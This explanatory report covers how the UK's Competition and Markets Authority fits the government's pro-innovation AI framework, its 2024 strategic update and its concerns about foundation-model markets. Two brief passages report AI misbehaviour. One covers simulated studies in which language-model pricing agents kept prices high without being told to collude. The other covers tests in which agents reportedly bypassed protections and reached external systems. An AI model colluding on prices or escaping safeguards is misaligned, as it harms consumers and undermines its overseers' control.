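# The Competition and Markets Authority in the UK's pro-innovation framework for AI regulation

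## What did the 2023 White Paper ask of regulators such as the CMA?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main regulator for competition and consumer protection. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through existing regulators, including the CMA. It would not create an AI regulator or, for the time being, pass an AI law. The government set out this plan in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which is a policy statement that ministers present to Parliament. The paper centres on five principles with no legal force, which each regulator was to apply using its existing powers.

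The CMA is a government department that works independently of ministers. In *The Competition and Markets Authority’s response to government’s White Paper* (June 2023), it summed up its job as investigating mergers and markets and enforcing competition and consumer protection law. It can block a merger that would substantially lessen competition, or allow it on conditions. In a market investigation, it looks at a whole market and can order changes even if no firm has broken the law. Under competition law, it acts against cartels, other anti-competitive agreements and dominant firms that abuse their position. Under consumer law, it acts against businesses that mislead customers or treat them unfairly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since added to these powers.

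The CMA is an awkward member of the group because it covers the whole economy, but only for certain kinds of harm. A shop's recommendation software and a cloud company's sale of computing power could both concern it, but only so far as they affect competition or the treatment of consumers. Ministers justified the plan by saying that regulators understand the risks "in their sectors". That describes the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which authorises financial firms, or the medicines and medical devices regulator better than it describes the CMA. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission are in much the same position as the CMA.

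### The design of the framework

In 2023, data protection, equality, product safety and consumer law already applied to many uses of AI, but businesses had complained to the government that these laws were confusing and sometimes inconsistent when taken together. The White Paper was meant to make the existing rules coherent.

The UK government saw no widely agreed general definition of AI, so the 2023 White Paper defines it by two characteristics that make it hard to regulate. The first is adaptivity. A system learns from data, finds patterns that people often cannot easily see, and may draw kinds of inference that its programmers never envisaged, which makes its results hard to explain. The second is autonomy. Some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Ministers saw no need for a strict legal definition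 because they were not writing new legal rules that would depend on one. Regulators could develop more specific definitions for their own fields.

In the 2023 White Paper, the government chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It did not assign risk ratings to whole sectors or types of model. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be low-risk even in critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators were also asked to consider what would be lost by not using AI, for instance in healthcare.

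This approach is harder to apply to foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data. Developers can adapt them to many tasks, so there is no single use to regulate. The government conceded that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any one regulator's remit (the subjects and powers that the law gives it), but it judged specific action on them premature.

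The five principles, which build on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, are these:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work safely, securely and reliably throughout their life, with continual identification and management of risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn how, when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
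- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of accountability.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

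The principles can conflict. To check whether an algorithm treats groups fairly, a regulator or firm may need sensitive personal data that it would otherwise avoid collecting. The government left these conflicts to regulators' judgement.

The government kept a set of central functions for itself. Officials would monitor whether the framework worked, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, watch for new developments, help regulators apply the principles consistently, and run a "sandbox" in which firms could get regulators' help with new products. They would also inform businesses and the public, and try to keep UK rules compatible with those abroad. The White Paper left open whether an independent body should take over these functions later. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the CMA coordinates with three other regulators, would continue, but its members had not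 created it to do all these jobs. The government argued that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing expert bodies.

Paragraph 63 contains the actual request to regulators. The government expected them to:

1. assess the five principles and apply them to uses of AI within their remits;
2. issue guidance on how the principles interact with existing law, with illustrations of what compliance looks like;
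3. help businesses that answer to several regulators by producing clear and consistent guidance, jointly where appropriate.

The White Paper also asked regulators to evaluate their own performance. Each regulator could at first decide how to apply the principles, and the timetable was loose. Six to twelve months after publication, the government would "encourage" key regulators to publish guidance.

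### What regulators could not do

The White Paper gave regulators no powers beyond those they already had in law. On contestability and redress, the UK government said its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so a person harmed by an AI decision could complain or sue only where existing law allowed it. The government also did not plan to extend any regulator's remit. In footnote 150, it warned that a regulator could face a legal challenge if it tried to enforce a principle beyond its remit and powers. Where a serious risk fell into a gap between regulators, they were to work with ministers on a remedy, which might mean legislation.

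In paragraph 8 of its response to the White Paper, the CMA said that without additional duties on developers, firms and business users, regulators "cannot directly enforce the principles and framework itself". They have to rely on areas where their existing responsibilities overlap with the government's aims. For example, an AI shopping assistant might favour products that earn its owner a commission, without the owner disclosing this. The owner would fall short of the transparency principle, but the CMA could not act on that alone. It would have to show that the concealment misled buyers in breach of consumer law, or find grounds in competition law.

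So the principles could influence what the CMA looked at and how it explained its work, but they could not expand what it could order a company to do.

### The CMA's place in the White Paper

The White Paper's plan relied on the CMA, but the document names it only once, in footnote 101. The footnote cites 2018 CMA material on vulnerable consumers, alongside similar items from the FCA and the energy regulator Ofgem.

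The White Paper says a little more about the CMA's subjects, consumer and competition law. It lists both among the laws that the government expected regulators to consider when interpreting fairness. It also says that consumer rights law may protect people who buy AI products, but that it was not yet clear whether the protection would be adequate. In a worked example about a fictional insurer that sets prices with AI, it includes general consumer protection law among the rules that might apply, but does not name the CMA among the regulators that might write joint guidance for the company. It names the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the FCA, and refers to the rest as "other relevant regulatory authorities".

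The publicity was more direct about the CMA's involvement. *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, the UK government's press notice issued with the White Paper, named the CMA, the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission as examples of regulators that ministers would empower to develop their own approaches to AI. *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, the government's July 2022 notice for an earlier draft of the policy, had listed the CMA among five regulators that would interpret and implement the draft's six principles. Ministers clearly meant the CMA to take part, but they gave it no task of its own.

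Paragraph 34 probably matters more for the CMA than the missing name. In it, the government placed several issues outside the framework, including access to data and to compute, the processing power that AI needs. Developers need huge amounts of both to train a foundation model, so whoever controls them can influence who is able to compete. The government observed that relatively few organisations develop foundation models, but discussed this as a problem of accountability along the supply chain, not of market power.

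The exclusion did not bind the CMA, whose powers come from statute, and the CMA had already opened a review of foundation models before its June 2023 response. But the exclusion left some of the most important competition questions in AI largely outside the principles that ministers wanted the CMA to apply.

### The objection that the principles are unenforceable, and the proposed duty

Before the White Paper came out, some of the more than 130 respondents to the 2022 draft worried that a non-statutory approach, with principles set out in policy but not in law, would be unenforceable. Some regulators also feared that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all.

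The UK government said that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and would be slow to adapt, so it would begin without legislation. It expected to place a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles later, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked well enough without one. The CMA supported this sequence and agreed that a duty could make the principles more effective.

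The reply answers only part of the objection. A duty to have due regard to the principles would have required the CMA to show that it had considered each one, but the CMA could still have concluded that a given principle called for no action in its field. The duty would also have applied to regulators, not companies, so a firm that ignored the fairness principle could still have been penalised only if it had also broken an existing law. The duty could have reassured regulators who were unsure whether they were allowed to consider the principles, and made it harder for any regulator to ignore the framework.

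In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which has the same title as the White Paper. It had received 409 written submissions. Over half of those who answered thought that the principles would cover the main risks of AI if regulators implemented them effectively, but some again doubted that anyone could enforce them, and most considered the existing routes to redress inadequate. Most respondents agreed that the duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates, and nearly a quarter added that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted further targeted legislation, and many suggested wider powers for regulators. Others warned that rushing the duty could disrupt both regulation and innovation.

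The UK government still expected to introduce the duty after a period without legislation, but said it would first evaluate whether a duty was "necessary and effective". Its evidence would include a review of gaps in regulators' powers and the strategic updates on AI that ministers had asked the CMA and other regulators to publish by 30 April 2024. The government offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise. It also cited the CMA's review of foundation models as its first example of a regulator acting in line with the principles, although the CMA had done that work under its existing powers.

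In the same response, ministers' interest in legislation shifted to the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. They made a case for future binding requirements on these companies, and accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" once governments understood the risks better. Such requirements would bind developers directly, unlike the duty.

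Labour took up this second idea after winning the general election of July 2024. Edwards and Bond report in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, included a promise to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But the background notes to the speech listed no AI-specific legislation, according to Taylor Wessing's summary, *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*.

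Nearly two years later, the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 still contained no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026 commercial technology and regulatory developments* (2026) found that AI featured only peripherally in other bills, mainly the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions. Ministers also found parliamentary time for a duty on regulators, but it concerned growth: the same bill would strengthen their duty to promote economic growth (Figueiredo, 2026). A separate Competition Reform Bill would change the CMA itself, and SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026) describes plans for faster, more predictable investigations and better decision-making.

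AI rose up the agenda again that autumn, by which time Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. The focus was now on the danger from very powerful systems. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that he now had a seat at the cabinet table (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The concrete proposals were narrower. Ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI-related risks, and look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI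 risks*, 2026).

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government wanted international agreement on safeguards before dedicated domestic legislation, and hoped to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get it, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December. The duty to have due regard had still not become law, so the CMA could still decide how much weight to give the five principles.

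## Who became responsible for competition, consumer protection, safety and accountability?

No document assigned any of the five principles to a particular regulator. Each regulator worked out its own responsibilities by comparing the principles with the laws it already enforced. The CMA did this in June 2023, telling ministers how far each principle fell within its remit. It noted that some might matter much more to other bodies.

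### The CMA's share of each principle

The CMA claimed the least responsibility for safety. It mostly works to prevent breaches of consumer rights and slow, indirect harms such as reduced innovation and higher costs for consumers. The CMA said it looks at safety only through these "narrow lenses", and contrasted itself with the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which takes a broader view. If an AI-controlled heater caught fire, product safety officials would deal with the danger, while the CMA might ask whether the seller had misled buyers about it.

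The CMA expects competition to ensure much of the security and robustness of AI systems, because firms that can lose customers have a reason to test their systems properly. That incentive is weaker when buyers cannot judge how a product works, and the CMA said it might then need to intervene. It cited its then-open investigations into whether Amazon and Google were doing enough about fake reviews, including whether their AI detection systems could withstand attempts to evade them. A weakness in those systems mattered to the CMA because it could leave shoppers relying on fake reviews.

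In September 2022, *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to DCMS Policy Paper* asked ministers to put more emphasis on long-term, structural harms. For example, control of chips, data and computing power could become concentrated, and the harm would be spread across many people over many years. Six months later, the White Paper left access to data and computing power outside the framework.

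Transparency fits the CMA's work much better. Informed customers can choose the products that suit them, which rewards firms for meeting their needs. A company whose chatbot gives false information to a shopper could face scrutiny under consumer law. Businesses need transparency too. If a smaller company's visibility to customers depends on a dominant platform's ranking system, it may want a guarantee that the platform is not favouring its own products. The CMA had already used transparency as a remedy. After it investigated hidden advertising on Instagram, Facebook promised to help users label paid endorsements and to use AI to spot any they might have left unlabelled.

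But the CMA did not want unlimited disclosure, which could expose confidential information or help people game a system. In 2022 it had also warned that showing customers how a pricing system works can make it easier for firms to collude, because competitors can see the same information. Its solution in 2023 was for firms to disclose everything to regulators, less to the public, and sometimes more to approved researchers than to the public.

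The CMA saw "considerable overlap" between fairness and its remit. Consumer law often protects people who know less than the trader, and competition law is meant to let the best products win. But much of the public concern about unfair AI is about bias. The CMA said it was not best placed to tackle all such bias, and that much of it was mainly a matter for equality law. Consumer or competition law may still apply if a system particularly affects vulnerable consumers, or if a firm charges customers different prices in a way that shuts out smaller rivals.

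The CMA holds firms responsible for the effects of the AI systems they deploy, so far as those effects fall within its remit, and a firm cannot blame its software. Unplanned collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose two petrol stations each use an algorithm to set prices, and both algorithms learn that undercutting the other only starts a price war. Prices stay high, as they would under a cartel, but the owners have never agreed anything or shared any information. The ban on anti-competitive agreements is difficult to apply here because there seems to be no agreement.

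In 2023 the CMA called this situation hypothetical and asked to discuss it with government. Experimental evidence has grown since then. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the CMA works with three other regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. It described studies in which agents built on language models kept prices above competitive levels without any instruction to collude. The studies used simulated markets, so they do not show how often this happens in real ones.

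The CMA pointed to existing routes for contestability and redress. Harmed customers or businesses can sue. They can also complain to an authority with the power to investigate, and if it finds an infringement, they may be able to claim damages based on that finding or receive money through a voluntary scheme. The CMA thought that a clear route to redress also deters misconduct. But it acknowledged that opaque algorithms make it hard for customers to hold firms to account, so it wanted regulators to have enough staff and expertise to look for harm themselves. The CMA chooses which cases to take up, so a complaint does not guarantee that anyone will contest a particular AI decision.

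### What the other regulators cover

The other regulators also started from their existing law. The FCA published an AI Update in April 2024 on how its rules apply to firms' use of AI. The FCA says it does not plan to add extra regulations for AI. Its main tools include the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and rules that make named senior managers accountable.

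Like the CMA, the ICO covers the whole economy, but only where an organisation handles personal data. The DRCF paper lists the ICO's concerns, which include accuracy, security and whether organisations collect more data than they need. If a system makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, the ICO expects a human to be meaningfully involved. Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting, radio spectrum and online safety, so it has power over AI products only in those areas. For instance, a chatbot that searches several websites might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act.

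The CMA referred much of the problem of bias to equality law, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces. The Commission is not a member of the DRCF.

| Regulator | Where it can act | A typical question about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Competition and consumer law, in all sectors | Does it mislead buyers or shut out competitors? |
| ICO | Personal data, in all sectors | Does it use more personal data than it needs? |
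| FCA | Financial services | Is the firm authorised, and do its customers get good outcomes? |
| Ofcom | Telecoms, broadcasting, spectrum and online safety | Could it show users illegal content, or show children harmful content? |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality law, in all sectors | Does it discriminate by race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic? |

Responsibility is clearest for competition, where the CMA leads, although the FCA and Ofcom have competition powers in their own sectors. The CMA is also the main consumer protection authority, but local trading standards officers and some sector regulators enforce consumer law too. Responsibility for safety is much more scattered, because safety covers faulty products, cyberattacks and harmful online content, and different bodies deal with each. All of the regulators hold firms to account, each under its own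 law, so a single failure can lead to several investigations or none.

### An insurer that sets prices with AI

The White Paper's fictional insurer shows how several regulators can have an interest in one system. Suppose the insurer's model sets higher prices in postcodes where people from one ethnic group are more likely to live. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could ask whether this is unlawful discrimination. The ICO could ask what personal data went into the model and whether a human has any real influence over the prices. The FCA, which regulates how insurers treat their customers, could ask whether those customers are getting good outcomes.

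The UK government suggested joint guidance from these three regulators and did not name the CMA. The omission is defensible because the FCA supervises insurers directly and can deal with most of the ways an insurer might mistreat its customers. The CMA would have more to add if the problem lay in the market as a whole, for instance if a single software company supplied pricing tools to most insurers and those tools kept premiums high.

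Still, the insurer would have to work out for itself how consumer law fits with the guidance. It might also get conflicting signals on whether to collect data on customers' ethnicity to check for bias.

### A personal AI agent

AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users as well as answering questions, involve more regulators at once. The DRCF gave the example of a large retailer's customer assistant that can recommend products, arrange deliveries, issue refunds and offer discounts. All four DRCF members could have an interest in it. The ICO might look at automated decisions about discounts or credit, and the FCA at any recommendation of store credit or insurance. Ofcom could be involved if the assistant searched other websites. The CMA might object to unfair contract terms, obstacles to refunds or the exchange of commercially sensitive information with competitors.

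In that example, one retailer runs the assistant and is the obvious company to hold responsible. A personal agent works for the customer and deals with many companies. Someone might ask an agent to replace a broken washing machine for less than £400. The user may experience this as one decision, but the agent searches their email for the old model number, compares shops, accepts a seller's terms, arranges credit, pays and passes on the delivery address.

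The ICO could ask whether the agent needed access to the whole inbox. Arranging the credit might require FCA authorisation. If the agent's owner took an undisclosed commission from the shop, the CMA could treat that as a consumer law problem. The CMA might also see a competition problem if a powerful company used its agent to steer buyers towards its own products. The DRCF warned that shops could end up competing to be picked by the agent rather than to offer the best product or price. If a defect later made the machine flood the kitchen, none of the DRCF's four members would be the natural regulator for the defect.

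*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement by the four regulators on 30 October, describes the work already under way at each regulator and how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter from the four to the Chancellor, the AI minister and two other cabinet ministers, setting out what the regulators expected of companies bringing agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". A company could, for example, have spoken to the CMA but not to the FCA.

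The FCA set out its own expectations a week later. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA told technology companies that calling themselves technology providers would not exempt them from authorisation. Whether they need it depends on what their agents do, and Parliament decides which activities require it. The FCA also asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

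### Where the remits leave gaps

Most of the problems in these examples are overlaps, where several regulators have an interest and the company has to satisfy them all. A gap is worse, because no regulator has the power or the duty to act. The most important gap, which the UK government conceded in the White Paper, is over the large language models that agents and many other products run on.

Existing regulators have some influence over model developers. The CMA can examine competition between them, and the ICO can examine the personal data they use for training. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that ten developers had changed their data practices, and quoted an ICO director's warning that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reported that the ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic,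 Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached external systems. Neely noted that these were enquiries and commitments, not penalties. The ICO was also discussing with government where current training practices are hard to reconcile with data protection law.

None of the four DRCF regulators has a general duty to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. A model might be unsafe without any misuse of personal data, misleading of consumers or loss of competition.

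The White Paper also left open how to divide liability along the supply chain among a model's developer, the company that builds a product with it and the business that uses the product. The CMA's policy of holding firms responsible for AI they deploy settles the simplest cases. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline was liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. But a shopper's agent might misread an offer from a shop's agent, which had relied on faulty stock data from a supplier's agent. The DRCF accepts that errors can cascade like this, making it harder to identify who is responsible or even which company the customer should complain to. Respondents to its call for views asked regulators to clarify legal responsibility across the chain and to consider the duties of the developers of the underlying models.

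Public services are also less well covered. Loosemore argues that the regulators' work on agents understandably focuses on protecting consumers rather than people using public services. He knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that claim benefits or deal with officials on someone's behalf.

The case for relying on existing regulators is still strong where they have clear powers. The FCA knows how insurers work, and a new AI regulator would have to learn this or ask the FCA. A new body also would not remove the overlaps between regulators. The washing machine purchase would still involve personal data, credit and consumer rights, and the company would have one more regulator to deal with.

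The financial industry broadly favours the current approach. UK Finance (2025), the banking trade body, opposed premature further regulation of AI agents. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the FCA's Mills Review of AI in financial services also recommended no AI-specific regulation and found the existing framework a strong foundation. Both were considering a sector that already has a powerful regulator, so their conclusions are weak evidence about AI models that no regulator clearly covers. The argument for a new duty or a new body is much stronger for those models.

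### What the DRCF can settle

The DRCF is most useful when two regulators have legitimate aims that conflict. For example, Google planned to replace third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to track people across websites. Less tracking could be good for privacy, but the CMA was investigating the effect on competition. The CMA cited its close work with the ICO on supervising Google's commitments as a model for such cases. It has also published joint statements with the ICO on competition and data protection, and with Ofcom on competition and online safety.

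This cooperation depends on goodwill. The DRCF (2026) describes itself as a voluntary forum, and its members keep their separate powers. If the CMA and the ICO disagreed about a product, the DRCF would have "no power to break a deadlock" (Rijo, 2026). It also cannot give its members new powers. Its March 2026 paper on agents was not a statement of its members' policy, and it left out wider social and environmental concerns because they fell outside its four members' remits.

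The DRCF's AI and Digital Hub gave businesses informal advice on questions that involved more than one regulator. A start-up building a shopping agent could ask about data protection and consumer law together. This matters most to small companies, which told the DRCF that they needed clearer guidance, especially on privacy rules. In 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, with agents as its first subject, to give businesses the regulators' joint insight into new technologies. Companies can learn from such advice which existing rules apply to their products, but the courts and Parliament must decide who is liable when the law is unclear and whether any regulator is responsible for the safety of the underlying model.

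## What did the CMA's April 2024 strategic update say, and did it answer the request?

On 14 February 2024 Michelle Donelan, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Kemi Badenoch, at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), wrote to Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive. In their *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State* (2024), the ministers asked the CMA to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April. Respondents to the White Paper had wanted more detail on how regulators would interpret and apply the five principles, so that industry could prepare and civil society could scrutinise their work.

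The ministers accepted that the CMA, as an independent regulator, was best placed to decide the form and content of its reply. In an annex, they suggested eight subjects for the reply to cover, from the CMA's legal responsibilities to its AI budget, and said the CMA could refer to existing material where that was enough.

The CMA (2024) published its *AI strategic update* on 29 April, a day before the deadline. Much of it summarised the CMA's earlier work, especially its review of foundation models.

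### Risks from AI in general

The CMA repeated two concerns from its earlier work on algorithms, about platforms that give their own products undue prominence and pricing software that makes collusion easier. It also warned that AI can help an established firm identify customers who are likely to leave and make special offers only to them. For example, a broadband company with a new local competitor could cut prices just for the households most likely to switch. The newcomer might then fail to win enough customers to survive, while other households kept paying the old price. This is hard to police because the customers who get the offers benefit at first.

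The CMA's main worry for consumers was false information. A chatbot may invent an answer, and fraudsters can use AI to mislead people more cheaply and on a larger scale. Labelling AI-generated content may not solve this, because watermarks are technically difficult and bad actors can fake them. Even people who know a system's limits may rely on it too much. The CMA acknowledged there was little research on how consumers understand AI's answers.

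It also found that responsibility can become unclear along the supply chain. If a developer does not tell a retailer where its model is unreliable, the retailer cannot properly warn shoppers who use a chatbot built on that model.

### Three risks in foundation-model markets

The CMA's strongest concerns were about a few large technology companies. Its strategic update only listed the three main risks, which the CMA had explained on 11 April in *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update paper from its review. Cardell said the CMA had begun the review "curious" and now had "real concerns", according to the CMA's press release.

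The argument starts with the ability and incentive of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. These firms control many of the things that AI developers need, or the products through which AI reaches customers, and they have existing businesses that AI could disrupt. An illustrative chart in the CMA's strategic update divides the supply chain into nine parts, from computing power to office software, and shows Google active in eight and Microsoft in seven.

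**Control of inputs.** Most developers rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also build models or invest in companies that do. A cloud company could restrict a competitor's access to protect its own model or an older business. For example, a new search engine might need a capable model to challenge Google, so anything that held back independent models could help Google keep its position in search. Expertise is also scarce. The CMA cited reports that OpenAI had offered Google researchers pay packages worth up to $10 million a year.

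**Distortion of choice.** Many people first use AI through a phone, search engine or office program they already have. The company that controls the product can preinstall its own assistant, bundle it with other software or make competing assistants work less well. Microsoft, for example, put its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing. This is convenient, but a user with an assistant built into their word processor has less reason to look for a better one. The company's advantage can grow if more use also brings in data that helps improve the model.

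The CMA found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the five companies and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Such a deal may give a developer money and computing power, and give its larger partner influence over what the developer builds and where it sells its products. A large company could use that influence to weaken a future competitor without buying it. The CMA noted that some deals fall outside merger control and that firms may have structured some of them to avoid it. But it accepted that independent developers may need partnerships to succeed, so it would judge each deal on its facts.

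The risks can reinforce one another. A cloud company might give a developer scarce computing power in return for a stake in the business, then build the developer's model into its own office software.

The CMA was warning about what might happen. It had not found that anyone had broken the law, and some of its evidence weighed against its concerns. Its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) cited a count of more than 120 models released since September 2023, which brought the known total to over 330. Some small models could run on a laptop without a cloud service. But a large number of models does not guarantee much competition among the most capable ones, and many developers still depended on the same cloud companies to train and distribute their models. The CMA was concerned that competition might not last, especially if network effects or access to data led most customers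 to a few providers.

### The CMA's six principles

The CMA was interested in foundation models before the White Paper. It told ministers in 2023 that its staff had identified them as a priority in August 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. But it launched its review five weeks after the White Paper came out, and it cited the government's request that regulators consider the five principles on the review's web page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023).

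In September 2023 the CMA proposed seven principles of its own for these markets. It then met more than 30 stakeholders and held a workshop with 45 people from universities and civil society. In April 2024 it confirmed six, after it merged "flexibility", the freedom to switch models or use several, into "choice".

| CMA principle | What it calls for | Nearest government principle |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restrictions | None |
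| Diversity | Customers have a variety of models, both open and closed | None |
| Choice | Customers can switch, use several services and take their data with them | None |
| Fair dealing | Firms do not shut out competitors, for instance by anti-competitive bundling | Fairness, in part |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers know the risks and limits of models | Transparency and explainability |
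| Accountability | Developers and deployers take responsibility for what they control | Accountability and governance |

Even the principles that match differ in emphasis. The government's fairness principle extends to discrimination, while the CMA's fair dealing principle is mainly about how firms treat competitors. On transparency, the government wanted people to be able to understand an AI system's decisions. The CMA was more concerned that developers tell the businesses using their models about the risks, and that those businesses tell their customers.

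The CMA's principles of access, diversity and choice deal with market power, which the government's five principles barely address. The access principle covers data and computing power, which ministers had left out of their framework.

The CMA's list has no direct counterpart to the government's principles of safety and of contestability and redress. Even if a market offered many models on fair terms, someone injured by one could go without compensation. The CMA argued that healthy competition can encourage firms to improve safety and reliability, but this works best when customers can notice faults before they buy.

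The government wrote its five principles for regulators to apply to all uses of AI, while the CMA wrote its six to guide companies in foundation-model markets. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted that the CMA's principles, like the government's, are not legally binding in themselves.

The CMA described its own principles as complementing the government's approach. But in the strategic update it listed the government's five principles only in a footnote and did not explain how it would apply them.

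### How far the CMA answered the ministers

| Subject that ministers suggested | What the CMA provided |
|---|---|
| How AI fits its legal responsibilities | A short account of its competition and consumer powers |
| Steps to adopt the five principles, with examples | No account of each principle; the five appear in a footnote |
| Guidance on the principles and existing law | None issued; guidance on consumer law under consideration |
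| Work on AI risks | A detailed account |
| Overlaps with other regulators | A brief mention of data protection, security, copyright and safety |
| Work with other regulators | A detailed account, including work overseas |
| Staff, budget and skills | Staff numbers for digital teams, but no AI budget or count of AI staff |
| Plans for the next 12 months | A detailed list, mostly for 2024 |

The CMA's staff figures cover digital work in general rather than AI specifically. It had over 80 people in its data unit, including behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists as well as people with AI expertise. It had around 70 in its Digital Markets Unit and planned to have about 200 working on its new powers over large digital firms. It had also appointed nine outside experts.

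The CMA had given more precise figures six months earlier. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Hayter, a senior director in the Digital Markets Unit, said that the CMA had no staff dedicated to AI governance (Hayter, 2023). It had nine data scientists and funding for five more. The foundation-model review had taken the equivalent of about ten full-time staff for four months. The CMA forms a team for each project and then moves people to other work, so any count of AI staff would be approximate. Still, the letter shows that the CMA could have given ministers a much better idea of its resources.

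Hayter was also franker about the CMA's powers. It could not make a business run specific prompts through an AI system and hand over the results. For example, if it suspected that a hotel chain's pricing software was helping to fix prices, it could not order the chain to run test cases. The bill then before Parliament would let the CMA test the systems of large firms it designated for special rules, but would not extend that power to its ordinary competition and consumer cases. The strategic update welcomed the new testing power without mentioning this limit. The omission mattered because ministers were planning to review gaps in regulators' powers.

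The CMA had made little progress on guidance. In June 2023 it had said it would consider how to provide guidance on the five principles. Ten months later it was considering guidance on consumer law, perhaps on chatbots, if it saw uncertainty that needed resolving. A shop that wanted to know what the CMA expected of its chatbot still had to work this out from general consumer law.

None of this broke the terms of the letter, which left the content to the CMA. The CMA also had a reasonable case for concentrating on foundation models, where it thought it had most to contribute. But ministers had asked for the updates partly because people wanted to know how regulators would apply the five principles. The CMA's 2023 response to the White Paper explains this much better than the update does, taking each principle in turn and giving examples. The letter allowed the CMA to refer readers to that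 response, which would have met much of the request, but the update does not mention it.

### Competition as an aim of AI policy

The CMA also warned the government that AI rules can keep out smaller competitors if they are so burdensome that only large firms can comply. For example, if every new model had to pass safety tests costing £5 million, Google could easily afford them, but a start-up might have to give up or sell itself to a larger company. But the CMA's April paper said that targeted, proportionate rules could increase consumers' confidence and help competition.

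It therefore supported the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's recommendation that ministers make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. The committee published its report on 2 February 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024). The committee believed that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them, and it wanted ministers to guard against regulatory capture, where regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules.

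In the government's response of 17 April, Donelan (2024) described a competitive market as important for innovation and pointed to the CMA's forthcoming powers, but did not adopt the recommendation. The committee's chair, Stowell (2024), repeated the call on 2 May. She wanted officials to consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed AI policies and standards, and to open their work to criticism from inside and outside government. Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that competition was already a core objective of the government's wider plan for digital regulation. She added that, before legislating on AI, ministers would need to consider whether new measures would unduly dampen competition.

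This only partly answered the committee. The CMA can act against companies, but the committee was also worried about the effects of the government's own decisions. The CMA could not use competition law to overturn a safety test that Parliament had made compulsory, however much the test favoured large firms. Donelan's commitment to consider competition before legislating came closer to what the committee wanted, but it did not cover all AI policy.

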